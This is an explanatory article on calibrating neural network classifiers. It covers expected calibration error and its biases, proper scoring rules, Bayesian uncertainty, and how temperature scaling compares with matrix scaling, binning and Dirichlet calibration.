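# Deep ensembles and temperature scaling as baselines for uncertainty and calibration methods

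## What calibrated uncertainty means and how it is measured

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the object in a photograph or the stage of disease in an eye scan. Neural networks do this well but not perfectly, and systems that use them often pass doubtful cases to a person. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe a diagnosis network that passes control to a doctor when its confidence is low. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) describe a similar arrangement for a post office, where a person would sort the letters whose zip codes a network reads with high uncertainty. Both arrangements depend on the network's probabilities, because a wrong diagnosis given a probability of 95% would not be passed to the doctor.

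Two simple methods for getting better probabilities from neural networks took their present form in 2017. Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's outputs with a single fitted number. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. Researchers have proposed many more elaborate methods before and since, and these two are now the baselines for testing them. How much a more elaborate method adds over the baselines depends partly on how one measures the quality of a probability, and the most popular measure has serious faults.

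A classifier network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. Training uses labelled examples to set the network's internal parameters, called weights. Developers hold back two further sets of labelled examples, a validation set for fitting settings such as the temperature and a test set for the final measurement.

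All these sets normally come from the same source, which makes the test data unshifted, but the data drift once the network is in use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distinguish shifted inputs from out-of-distribution inputs. Shifted inputs still belong to one of the known classes but look different, such as a rotated digit or a blurred photograph. Out-of-distribution inputs belong to none of the known classes, such as a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Accuracy usually falls on shifted inputs, and confidence should fall with it. An out-of-distribution input has no correct label, so accuracy is undefined and researchers can only check whether the network's confidence drops.

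### Calibration and its error

A network is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the frequency with which it is right: of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 are correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

This definition applies to groups of predictions and covers only the top class, but lower-ranked classes sometimes matter more. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The doctor needs both probabilities to be accurate. Stricter definitions therefore require calibration for each class separately, or for the whole list of probabilities at once.

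The reliability diagram makes calibration visible. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated network gives points on the diagonal; an overconfident one gives points below it. When Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, a five-layer network of 1990s design lay close to the diagonal. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. (The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a dramatic gap may concern a handful of cases.)

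Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, drops the sign, and weights the gap by the bin's share of all N predictions:

ECE = Σ (number in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at 95% confidence and gets 51 right, an accuracy of 85%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It makes the other 40 at 65% confidence and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 65%, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.06. This means confidence differs from accuracy by six percentage points on average, all due to overconfidence in the 95% bin.

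### Proper scoring rules

A useless model can easily have a low ECE. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats. A model that outputs 50% for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dog from a cat. More generally, a model that always outputs the overall class frequencies has no calibration error. Weather forecasters encountered this problem long ago, because a forecast that gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is always calibrated.

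Proper scoring rules close this loophole. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest possible average penalty, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. For example, if the true chance of rain is 70% and the penalty is the squared error between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

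The two most common strictly proper scoring rules in the neural network literature are the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. The NLL is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Some papers also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Lower is better for both scores. They differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A true label given probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the NLL sum, and one given probability 0.0001 adds about 9.2. The NLL penalty has no upper limit, whereas the undivided Brier penalty never exceeds 2. Ovadia and colleagues criticize the NLL because a few tiny probabilities can dominate it, and the Brier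 score because it is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

For yes-or-no forecasts, a strictly proper score also reflects the quality of decisions based on the forecasts. Suppose a clinic treats a patient whenever the predicted probability of disease exceeds a threshold t, and incurs a loss of 1 − t for each missed case and t for each needless treatment. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) builds on an older result that a strictly proper score is a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds. A better score therefore means better decisions on average across clinics with different thresholds, but not necessarily at a particular clinic.

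What connects these scores to calibration is a decomposition. Statisticians had it early on for the Brier score, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved it for every strictly proper score over a finite set of outcomes:

expected score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall frequencies, so it depends only on the data. Discrimination, which Bröcker calls resolution, measures how much the observed frequencies differ across forecasts, and so how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. The calibration term measures how far the forecasts are from the frequencies observed when those forecasts are made.

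The 100 predictions above can illustrate these terms. The event is "the prediction is correct", which happened 77 times, and the confidences are scored by squared error. The uncertainty term is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771. The table compares the original confidences, a corrected version that replaces 95% with 85%, and a constant 77% for every prediction.

| Confidences | ECE | Discrimination | Calibration term | Brier score |
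|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60, 65% on 40 | 0.06 | 0.0096 | 0.0060 | 0.1735 |
| 85% on 60, 65% on 40 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0 | 0.1675 |
| 77% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1771 |

The flat forecast ties for the best ECE but has the worst Brier score of the three, behind even the overconfident original, because it gives a doctor no way to choose which cases to look at.

The improvement from the first row to the second is 0.0060, exactly the calibration term. In general, calibration error under a proper score equals the improvement from the best possible reworking of the model's own outputs, a fact used in *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026). Temperature scaling reworks the model's outputs, so it can gain at most the calibration term. A deep ensemble adds networks and can also improve discrimination, which a comparison on ECE alone will miss.

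Researchers still report ECE mostly because it is intuitive and popular, which is the reason Ovadia and colleagues give for including it. A better reason is that a proper score is a single total, which does not show how much of the loss comes from miscalibration. Someone who has to set a threshold for referral may want to know this. Developers already train networks by minimising a proper score, usually the NLL, but Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that the resulting networks are often miscalibrated anyway.

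### How binning distorts the number

ECE is an estimate of the true calibration error, and binning can bias it in either direction. The estimate is too low when errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a bin runs from 90% to 100% and holds 50 predictions at 92% confidence, all correct, and 50 at 98%, of which 45 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE, even though every confidence in it is off by eight percentage points. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can underestimate calibration error but not overestimate it. They also measured a root-mean-square version of ECE on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, for a network that had already been given a standard correction. The estimate was 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

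When data are limited, by contrast, noise biases the estimate upward. Ten predictions at 70% confidence will often include six or eight correct ones by chance, and because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences distributed like those of a real image network, and computed its binned error on samples of 200 predictions. Over a million simulations, the estimated error was systematically and substantially above zero. Whether the estimate is too high or too low in a given study depends on the sample size, the number of bins and the model.

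The distortion is large enough to change which method ranks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three corrections, including temperature scaling, on ten image networks. Selecting a correction by the usual binned error gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three of the ten networks, while using adaptively chosen bins gave the same choice for seven. The exact counts deserve some caution because that estimate itself came from a curve fitted to data. Nixon and colleagues also found that the ranking of corrections changed drastically with the calibration measure. One of their examples is histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin and so optimises nearly the same quantity that ECE reports. On ImageNet, it cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

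Better estimators exist, but they have not solved the problem. Berta and colleagues built a benchmark from 176 real two-class classifiers, redrawing the labels from known probabilities so that the true calibration error was known. Most estimators that fit their bins or curves to the evaluation data overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of trials. The median true error was 0.012. When two methods differ by a percentage point of ECE or less on a small test set, their ranking may depend more on the bins and the sample than on the methods.

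### Uncertainty about the model

A confidence of 60% can have different causes. A scan may be so blurred that experts disagree about it, and more scans like it would not resolve the disagreement. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the labels. Or the scan may be sharp but unlike anything in the training data, so the data don't determine what the network should output. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the features it receives. For instance, adding the patient's age to the inputs may make some of the noise predictable.

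An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. Its softmax output can reflect noisy labels, but it does not account for other weight settings that would have fitted the training data about equally well. Gal and Ghahramani sketch an example in which a point far from all the training data receives a probability of 1 only because the fitted function keeps rising in that direction.

A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution over the weights instead. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and updates it on the training data D by Bayes' rule to get the posterior:

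p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict the label y of a new input x, it averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes averaging predictions over all plausible networks as using an ensemble of infinitely many networks. The average is less confident where those networks disagree.

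Nobody can compute the posterior over the weights exactly for a network of practical size. The denominator p(D) is an integral over all possible values of the weights, which may number in the millions, and because the network is non-linear, the integral has no closed-form solution. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds that training can end in many separate regions of weight space with almost the same loss, so an approximation that describes one region well may miss all the others.

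Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Blundell and colleagues give every weight its own independent bell curve and adjust the curves by gradient descent to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each weight needs a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of parameters. Independent bell curves cannot represent weights that vary together, and they centre on a single region of possible weight values.

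MC dropout takes even less compute. Dropout deletes random units of a network at each training step to prevent overfitting, and developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network many times with different random deletions, and average the results. They showed that ordinary dropout training is equivalent to variational inference in a related probabilistic model (a deep Gaussian process), with an approximating distribution that sets random columns of the weight matrices to zero. Any network trained with dropout can therefore supply these estimates without retraining, though each prediction requires extra passes.

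Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) make no assumption about the posterior's shape. They draw many weight settings from it and average their predictions, which has traditionally taken a great deal of computation. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that this objection is out of date because sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the training that found it, compared with 10 or 100 times as long with older methods. They advocate sampling but acknowledge that its current uses typically involve only millions of parameters. They also hold that deep ensembles validly approximate the posterior only in special cases, though they call them a strong and robust baseline. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and rate ensembles the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, ahead of most methods designed to be Bayesian.

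## Temperature scaling against five rival corrections

Temperature scaling is a post-hoc calibration method that corrects a trained network's probabilities without changing its weights. It needs neither a distribution over weights nor a second network. Guo and colleagues popularized it in a 2017 paper in which they investigated the causes of overconfidence in modern networks and compared temperature scaling with five more flexible corrections.

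### Why accurate networks became overconfident

Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks, so the 2017 results were surprising. The CIFAR-100 comparison was between LeNet, the older network, and a 110-layer ResNet, a design whose shortcut connections make very deep networks trainable. LeNet misclassified 44.92% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.85%. The ResNet misclassified only 27.83%, but its ECE was 16.53%.

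Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to how training lowers the NLL. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a true label from 90% to 99% cuts that example's loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Few training images are still misclassified, so the extra confidence rarely raises the loss. But the network misclassifies some new images, and it now does so with high confidence.

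The training curves of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 fit this account. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training step size dropped tenfold, and test error and NLL both fell immediately. The test NLL then got worse for the rest of training, while the test error improved from 29% to 27%, so stopping at the best NLL would have sacrificed some accuracy. The temperature needed to correct the network also rose throughout training.

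Four further tests varied one setting at a time:

- **Depth.** With 64 filters (learned pattern detectors) in each layer, ResNets with more layers had a substantially higher ECE.
- **Width.** With the depth fixed at 14 layers, adding filters also raised the ECE, even where it reduced the classification error.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the values inside a network to make training easier. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate and less well calibrated, whatever the learning rate.
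- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, which developers had come to use less. Increasing it for a 110-layer ResNet kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

The paper says it cannot claim causality from these tests, although its conclusion refers to "strong effects" on calibration. Changing one setting at a time gives better evidence than comparing an old network with a new one, because the two differ in many ways. But each test used one kind of network, and all four settings also affect how closely a network fits its training data, so they may affect calibration only through that fit. Size alone is probably too simple an explanation. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, in which calibration does not worsen steadily as parameters are added.

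### From Platt scaling to a single temperature

John Platt introduced the parent of temperature scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers that output a score but no probability. Platt scaling turns the score z into the probability of the positive class:

P(positive) = σ(az + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The number a stretches or shrinks the scores, and c shifts them all towards one class. Guo and colleagues describe a version that keeps the network fixed and sets a and c to minimise the NLL on the validation set.

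With K classes, z becomes a list of K logits. The direct generalisation is softmax(Wz + c), where W is a K × K matrix and c is a list of K offsets. Guo and colleagues call this matrix scaling. Keeping only the diagonal of W gives vector scaling, in which each class has its own multiplier and offset. Temperature scaling simplifies this further by using the same multiplier for every class and dropping the offsets.

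q = softmax(z / T), with T > 0

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature brings them closer together, until at very high values every class gets 1/K. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top class. For example, take an image with logits 4, 2 and 0:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities at T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
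| Logits divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities at T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number. This keeps their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

Finding T is easy because of the shape of the validation loss. Write b = 1/T, and let z_ik be the logit of validation example i for class k, y_i its true class and q_ik its probability after scaling. The average NLL over n examples is

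L(b) = (1/n) Σ_i [ log Σ_k exp(b z_ik) − b z_i,y_i ]

and its slope is

dL/db = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_k q_ik z_ik − z_i,y_i ]

The first term in the slope is the logit one would expect if the true class were drawn at random from the scaled probabilities. The second is the logit of the actual true class. Differentiating again gives the average variance of the logits under those probabilities. A variance is never negative, so L is convex in b: its graph is a bowl with no false low points. At the bottom the slope is zero, and therefore

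average logit of the true class = average logit expected under the softmax

Suppose the validation set holds 100 images, each with logits of 4, 2 and 0 in some order across three classes. The true class has the top logit in 67 of them, the middle one in 24 and the lowest in 9, so the average true-class logit is (67 × 4 + 24 × 2) / 100 = 3.16. Fitting the temperature makes the average expected logit under the softmax equal this value. At T = 1 the expected logit is 3.70, which is too high because the network is overconfident. At T = 2 it is 3.15, so the fitted temperature is just under 2. Because the fit matches average logits, average confidence may not exactly equal accuracy afterwards on real data, where the logits differ from image to image.

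Guo and colleagues also derive the formula by starting from this equality. Of all the ways to assign probabilities to the validation examples that agree with the labels on this one average, temperature scaling gives the highest total entropy, meaning that its probabilities are the most spread out.

Temperature scaling fails if the network classifies every validation example correctly, which can easily happen by luck when the validation set is small. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the best temperature is zero, which gives every prediction a probability of 1. Two remedies are to forbid temperatures below 1 and to smooth the labels slightly. If the network makes at least one mistake on the validation set, there is exactly one best temperature.

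Guo and colleagues found the temperature in about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. However, in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) ran the code released with the 2017 paper on 1,365 tabular classification problems and found that it often failed to converge. On average it raised the Brier score by 0.0112, whereas two other implementations of the same formula lowered it by 0.0024. The code's owners have since fixed the fault, but earlier papers that used the code may have reported improvements over a faulty baseline.

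### How the five rivals work

Vector and matrix scaling adjust the logits. The other three rivals adjust probabilities directly and make no assumption about the shape of the correction.

Histogram binning replaces each predicted probability with how often the event happened among validation predictions in the same bin. If events predicted with 80% to 90% probability happened 70% of the time, a new prediction of 84% becomes 70%. The user chooses the number of bins and their edges.

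Isotonic regression fits the bin edges as well as each bin's corrected probability. The result is the staircase function that minimises squared error on the validation set, subject to the rule that a higher original probability never gets a lower corrected one. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages the corrected probabilities from many binning schemes, weighting each scheme by its posterior probability given the validation data.

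All three were designed for yes-or-no predictions. To use them with K classes, Guo and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each class against all the rest, rescaled the K results to add up to one, and predicted the class with the largest result. Because each class has its own correction, the predicted class can change. Each correction is also fitted to few positive examples. On ImageNet, for example, the validation set had 25,000 images for 1,000 classes, or about 25 images of each class.

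The logit methods differ in how many parameters they fit. For 100 classes, temperature scaling fits one, vector scaling 200 and matrix scaling 10,100. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, matrix scaling would fit about a million.

### What the comparison found

The experiments covered 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. The validation sets ranged from 872 sentences to the 25,000 ImageNet images and came from the same source as the test data, and a temperature fitted this way can fail once the data shift. The table gives the ECE in percent, computed with 15 bins, for 11 of the 19 combinations. Birds and Cars contain photographs of about 200 bird species and about 200 car models, and SVHN contains images of house numbers. 20 News and Reuters contain news articles. SST contains sentences from film reviews, which a network sorts into two or five grades of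 sentiment.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning | Isotonic | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | **1.85** | 3.00 | 21.13 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 4.12 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | **1.74** | 4.29 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 | **0.54** |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | **1.26** | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 5.46 |
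| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85 | **2.02** | 2.09 | 13.24 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 3.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | **1.86** | 2.23 | did not converge | 4.36 | 4.77 | 3.56 |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 | **0.14** | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 20 News | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | **3.60** | 5.52 | 4.98 |
| Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 | **0.66** | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| SST, two grades | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 | **1.65** | 2.27 |
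| SST, five grades | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.09 | **1.65** | 2.61 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which fits 10,100 parameters, raised it to 25.49%. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments, so Guo and colleagues overstate its results when they write that it outperformed all the other methods on the image tasks. It did not have the lowest ECE in any of the four text experiments. Histogram binning did better on Cars and 20 News, and isotonic regression did better on both SST tasks. On Reuters, where the model was already well calibrated, temperature scaling slightly raised the ECE.

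None of these defeats is large. On Cars, 20 News and the two SST tasks the winner leads by between 0.19 and 0.91 percentage points, on test sets of 1,821 to 7,528 examples, and differences of that size can depend on the bins. The supplement to the paper also gives the NLL for every experiment, and there the order is reversed:

| Task | Lowest ECE | NLL of that method | NLL with temperature | NLL uncorrected |
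|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Histogram binning | 0.798 | 0.531 | 0.549 |
| 20 News | Histogram binning | 1.050 | 0.739 | 0.795 |
| SST, two grades | Isotonic regression | 0.291 | 0.274 | 0.337 |
| SST, five grades | Isotonic regression | 1.166 | 1.117 | 1.148 |

In three of these four tasks, the method with the best ECE left the network with a worse NLL than it had before any correction. Temperature scaling had a lower NLL than all three binning methods in all 19 experiments. The binning methods did worse partly because they merge distinct predictions, which reduces discrimination. Also, a bin with no positive validation examples gives a class a probability of zero or close to it, which greatly increases the NLL when that class is the true one.

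Binning also reduced accuracy. Histogram binning raised the ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 from 27.83% to 34.78%, and ResNet-152's error on ImageNet from 22.31% to 48.10%. Few users would accept that for a better ECE. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger comparison of nearly 2,000 experiments, where binning methods ranked well on ECE but harmed the Brier score.

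Vector scaling is the closest rival. Measured by NLL, it beat temperature scaling in ten experiments, lost in eight and tied in one, and the two differed by less than 0.01 in every experiment except Birds. The advantage of temperature scaling over vector scaling is therefore mostly convenience. On CIFAR-100, vector scaling took at least a hundred times as long to fit, though both methods are fast compared with training the network.

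### Few dimensions or too little data

Guo and colleagues concluded from these results that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". On this view, a network's confidences are wrong only because its logits are off by a common factor, so a correction with more parameters can't fix anything more. A more mundane explanation is that such a correction could fix more, but a few thousand validation examples are too few to fit it well.

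The failure of matrix scaling doesn't show whether the miscalibration is simple. Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, with 1/T on the diagonal of W and zeros elsewhere, so with unlimited validation data it could not have a higher NLL than temperature scaling. Its poor results must therefore come from the fitting. On CIFAR-100 it had only 5,000 images to estimate 10,100 parameters, and the ResNet's test error rose from 27.83% to 38.77%, a typical sign of overfitting. On CIFAR-10 it had the same number of images to estimate only 110 parameters, and the damage nearly disappeared. Its NLL for the ResNet was even slightly lower than temperature scaling's, at 0.205 against 0.210. Guo and colleagues also say that a correction with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small validation set.

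Vector scaling is much better evidence for their claim. On CIFAR-100 it had 25 images for every fitted number and could give each class a different multiplier. The multipliers came out nearly equal, so the result was almost the same as using a single temperature. If some classes had needed a much stronger correction than others, vector scaling had a fair chance of showing it. It could not show errors that involve pairs of classes, such as giving too much probability to "wolf" for images of dogs, because only the off-diagonal entries of a matrix can represent those.

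Testing for such errors requires fitting the whole matrix without overfitting. Berta and colleagues did this in 2025 by applying a temperature first and then penalising every departure from it, with penalties that weaken as the validation set grows. They used CIFAR outputs from the same kinds of network as in 2017. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature alone reduced the NLL by 0.602, and the penalised matrix reduced it by 0.608. Without penalties, matrix scaling increased the NLL by more than 35. Across the eight combinations of a modern network with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, temperature alone achieved 94% to 99% of the penalised matrix's improvement.

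LeNet was the exception. There the temperature reduced the NLL by 0.134 on CIFAR-100, about half of the 0.273 that the penalised matrix achieved, and on CIFAR-10 it managed less than a third. (Guo and colleagues had seen no gain from vector scaling on their own LeNet, so the result may depend on how the network was trained or the correction fitted.)

Both explanations are partly right. Overfitting accounts for the bad results of matrix scaling. But for modern image networks trained in the usual way, nearly all the miscalibration that a linear correction can remove is a common factor in the logits. This makes sense if the main fault is excess confidence built up late in training, which inflates all the logits together. LeNet had little of this excess confidence, and its remaining miscalibration was less uniform. "Intrinsically" is too strong a word, because the finding applies to a type of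 network trained in a particular way. Later calibration methods have tried to exploit the miscalibration that a common factor doesn't account for.

### Why no other linear correction keeps every prediction

Temperature scaling became standard with little theory behind it. Mattei and Loureiro collected and proved several of its properties, some long known in other fields. In 2017, Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use in calibration, but the statistician David Cox had fitted the same one-parameter model to yes-or-no forecasts in 1958. He used the fitted parameter, b, to test calibration. A calibrated forecaster would have a b of 1, and a value between 0 and 1 means the probabilities vary too much. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

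One of the proofs confirms that the temperature does what its users want. For any single input, raising T always increases the entropy of the probabilities, unless they are already all equal. The same is true of other common measures of spread, and the top probability can only fall. This does not carry over to averages across inputs. If a network predicts "cat" for 30% of the probability mass in a dataset, a higher temperature need not move that share closer to an even split. A hospital that uses average probabilities to estimate how common a disease is could therefore find its estimate further off after the correction. (Nor does it carry over to whole passages of text from a language model, which applies the temperature one word-piece at a time.)

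Among all predictions with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, and one wants a less certain prediction with an entropy of 0.9. A temperature of about 2.7 achieves this and gives probabilities of roughly 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62. The result holds whenever the original prediction has a single top class and no zero probabilities. Validation labels are still needed to determine which entropy is right.

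Mattei and Loureiro's result on accuracy bears most directly on the five rivals. They prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form softmax(Wz + c) that keeps the predicted class for every possible set of logits. When all the logits are zero, every class ties for first place and must still tie after the correction, so the offsets in c are all equal. Other ties imply that, within each column of W, the off-diagonal entries are equal and the diagonal entry exceeds them by a positive amount b, which is the same for every column. W therefore multiplies the logits by b and adds the same number to each. This addition does not change the softmax, so the correction is temperature scaling with T = 1/b.

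Any other vector or matrix correction must therefore change the predicted class for some conceivable input. Mattei and Loureiro take this as a reason to prefer temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers. The practical effect depends on how many real inputs change class, and some of those changes may correct errors. In the 2017 experiments, vector scaling moved the error rate by about half a percentage point or less in nearly every case, and on 20 News it lowered the error from 20.06% to 19.89%. The theorem guarantees that temperature scaling will leave accuracy unchanged, which is useful when a network has already passed its tests. It does not explain why the resulting probabilities are so well calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro consider that an open question, because even in very simple settings the ideal correction is generally not linear in the logits.

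## Later calibration methods against a single temperature

A two-class case in the 2025 paper by Berta and colleagues makes clear why the ideal correction is rarely a single temperature. The inputs of each class follow a bell curve, and a logistic regression sorts them. Its logit s then also follows a bell curve within each class, with means m₁ and m₀ and variances v₁ and v₀. If the classes make up shares π₁ and π₀ of the data, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of class 1, the logarithm of its probability divided by that of class 0:

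log-odds = log(π₁/π₀) + ½ log(v₀/v₁) + (s − m₀)²/(2v₀) − (s − m₁)²/(2v₁)

The s² terms cancel only if the two variances are equal. Otherwise the ideal correction is quadratic in s, and dividing s by a constant cannot produce it. A single temperature is exactly right if both variances equal v, the classes are equally common, and their means are m and −m. The log-odds then reduce to 2ms/v, which is temperature scaling with T = v/(2m). For logits that average 4 in one class and −4 in the other, with a variance of 16 in each, T is 2.

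Real networks rarely meet these conditions, so better methods should exist. Researchers have tried more flexible corrections to trained networks, and training losses meant to produce calibrated networks from the start. On unshifted data, the best of these methods beat a single temperature fairly often, but usually only by a little on modern image networks.

### Corrections with more parameters

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, started from miscalibration in individual classes, which the usual ECE misses. After they fitted a temperature to a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a statistical test at the 1% level found no significant miscalibration in its confidence. But its probabilities for one class were off in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class were off in the opposite direction, so a single temperature for all classes cannot fix both.

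Their method, Dirichlet calibration, takes its name from a family of distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to one. If the network's outputs for each true class follow such a distribution, Bayes' rule gives the correction

softmax(W ln q + b)

where q is the list of original probabilities. This is matrix scaling applied to log-probabilities instead of logits, and it includes temperature scaling as a special case. To prevent the overfitting that ruined matrix scaling in 2017, Kull and colleagues penalised the off-diagonal entries of W and the offsets in b, and left the diagonal free. They chose the strength of the penalties by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on one part of the validation set and scores on the rest. They also gave matrix scaling the same penalties.

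The tests covered 14 trained networks: six on CIFAR-10, six on CIFAR-100 and two on SVHN. The table shows how often each method scored better than temperature scaling. Classwise ECE measures the calibration of each class's probabilities separately and combines the results.

| Correction | Better classwise ECE | Better ECE | Better NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration with penalties | 11 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
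| Vector scaling | 11 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Matrix scaling with penalties | 10 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Dirichlet calibration mostly fixed the fault it was designed for, but it only tied with temperature scaling on NLL. Penalised matrix scaling did better. Where it beat temperature scaling, its NLL was lower by 0.002 to 0.018, except on the two LeNets, where it was lower by 0.058 and 0.163. On a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the NLL from 1.802 to 0.945, and penalised matrix scaling reduced it to 0.933.

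Kull and colleagues also tested whether networks make errors that involve pairs of classes, which vector scaling cannot represent, by setting the off-diagonal entries of each fitted matrix to zero. This made the NLL worse for eight networks and made almost no difference for the other six. For those eight, the full matrix also beat vector scaling, and it did so again on new data splits for every network they could retrain. These results show that some networks do make pairwise errors, but that correcting them helps only a little.

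The penalised matrix also changed some of the predicted classes, which lowered the error rate for ten of the 14 networks and raised it by less than half a percentage point for the other four.

Temperature scaling does much worse outside deep learning. Kull and colleagues ran 11 other classifiers on 21 small datasets and ranked seven options, including no correction, by NLL. Dirichlet calibration had an average rank of 2.25, and temperature scaling had one of 4.61. The gap was widest for AdaBoost, which here combined many decision trees, with average ranks of 1.4 and 5.9. For the only neural network in the set, the ranks were 2.2 and 2.9.

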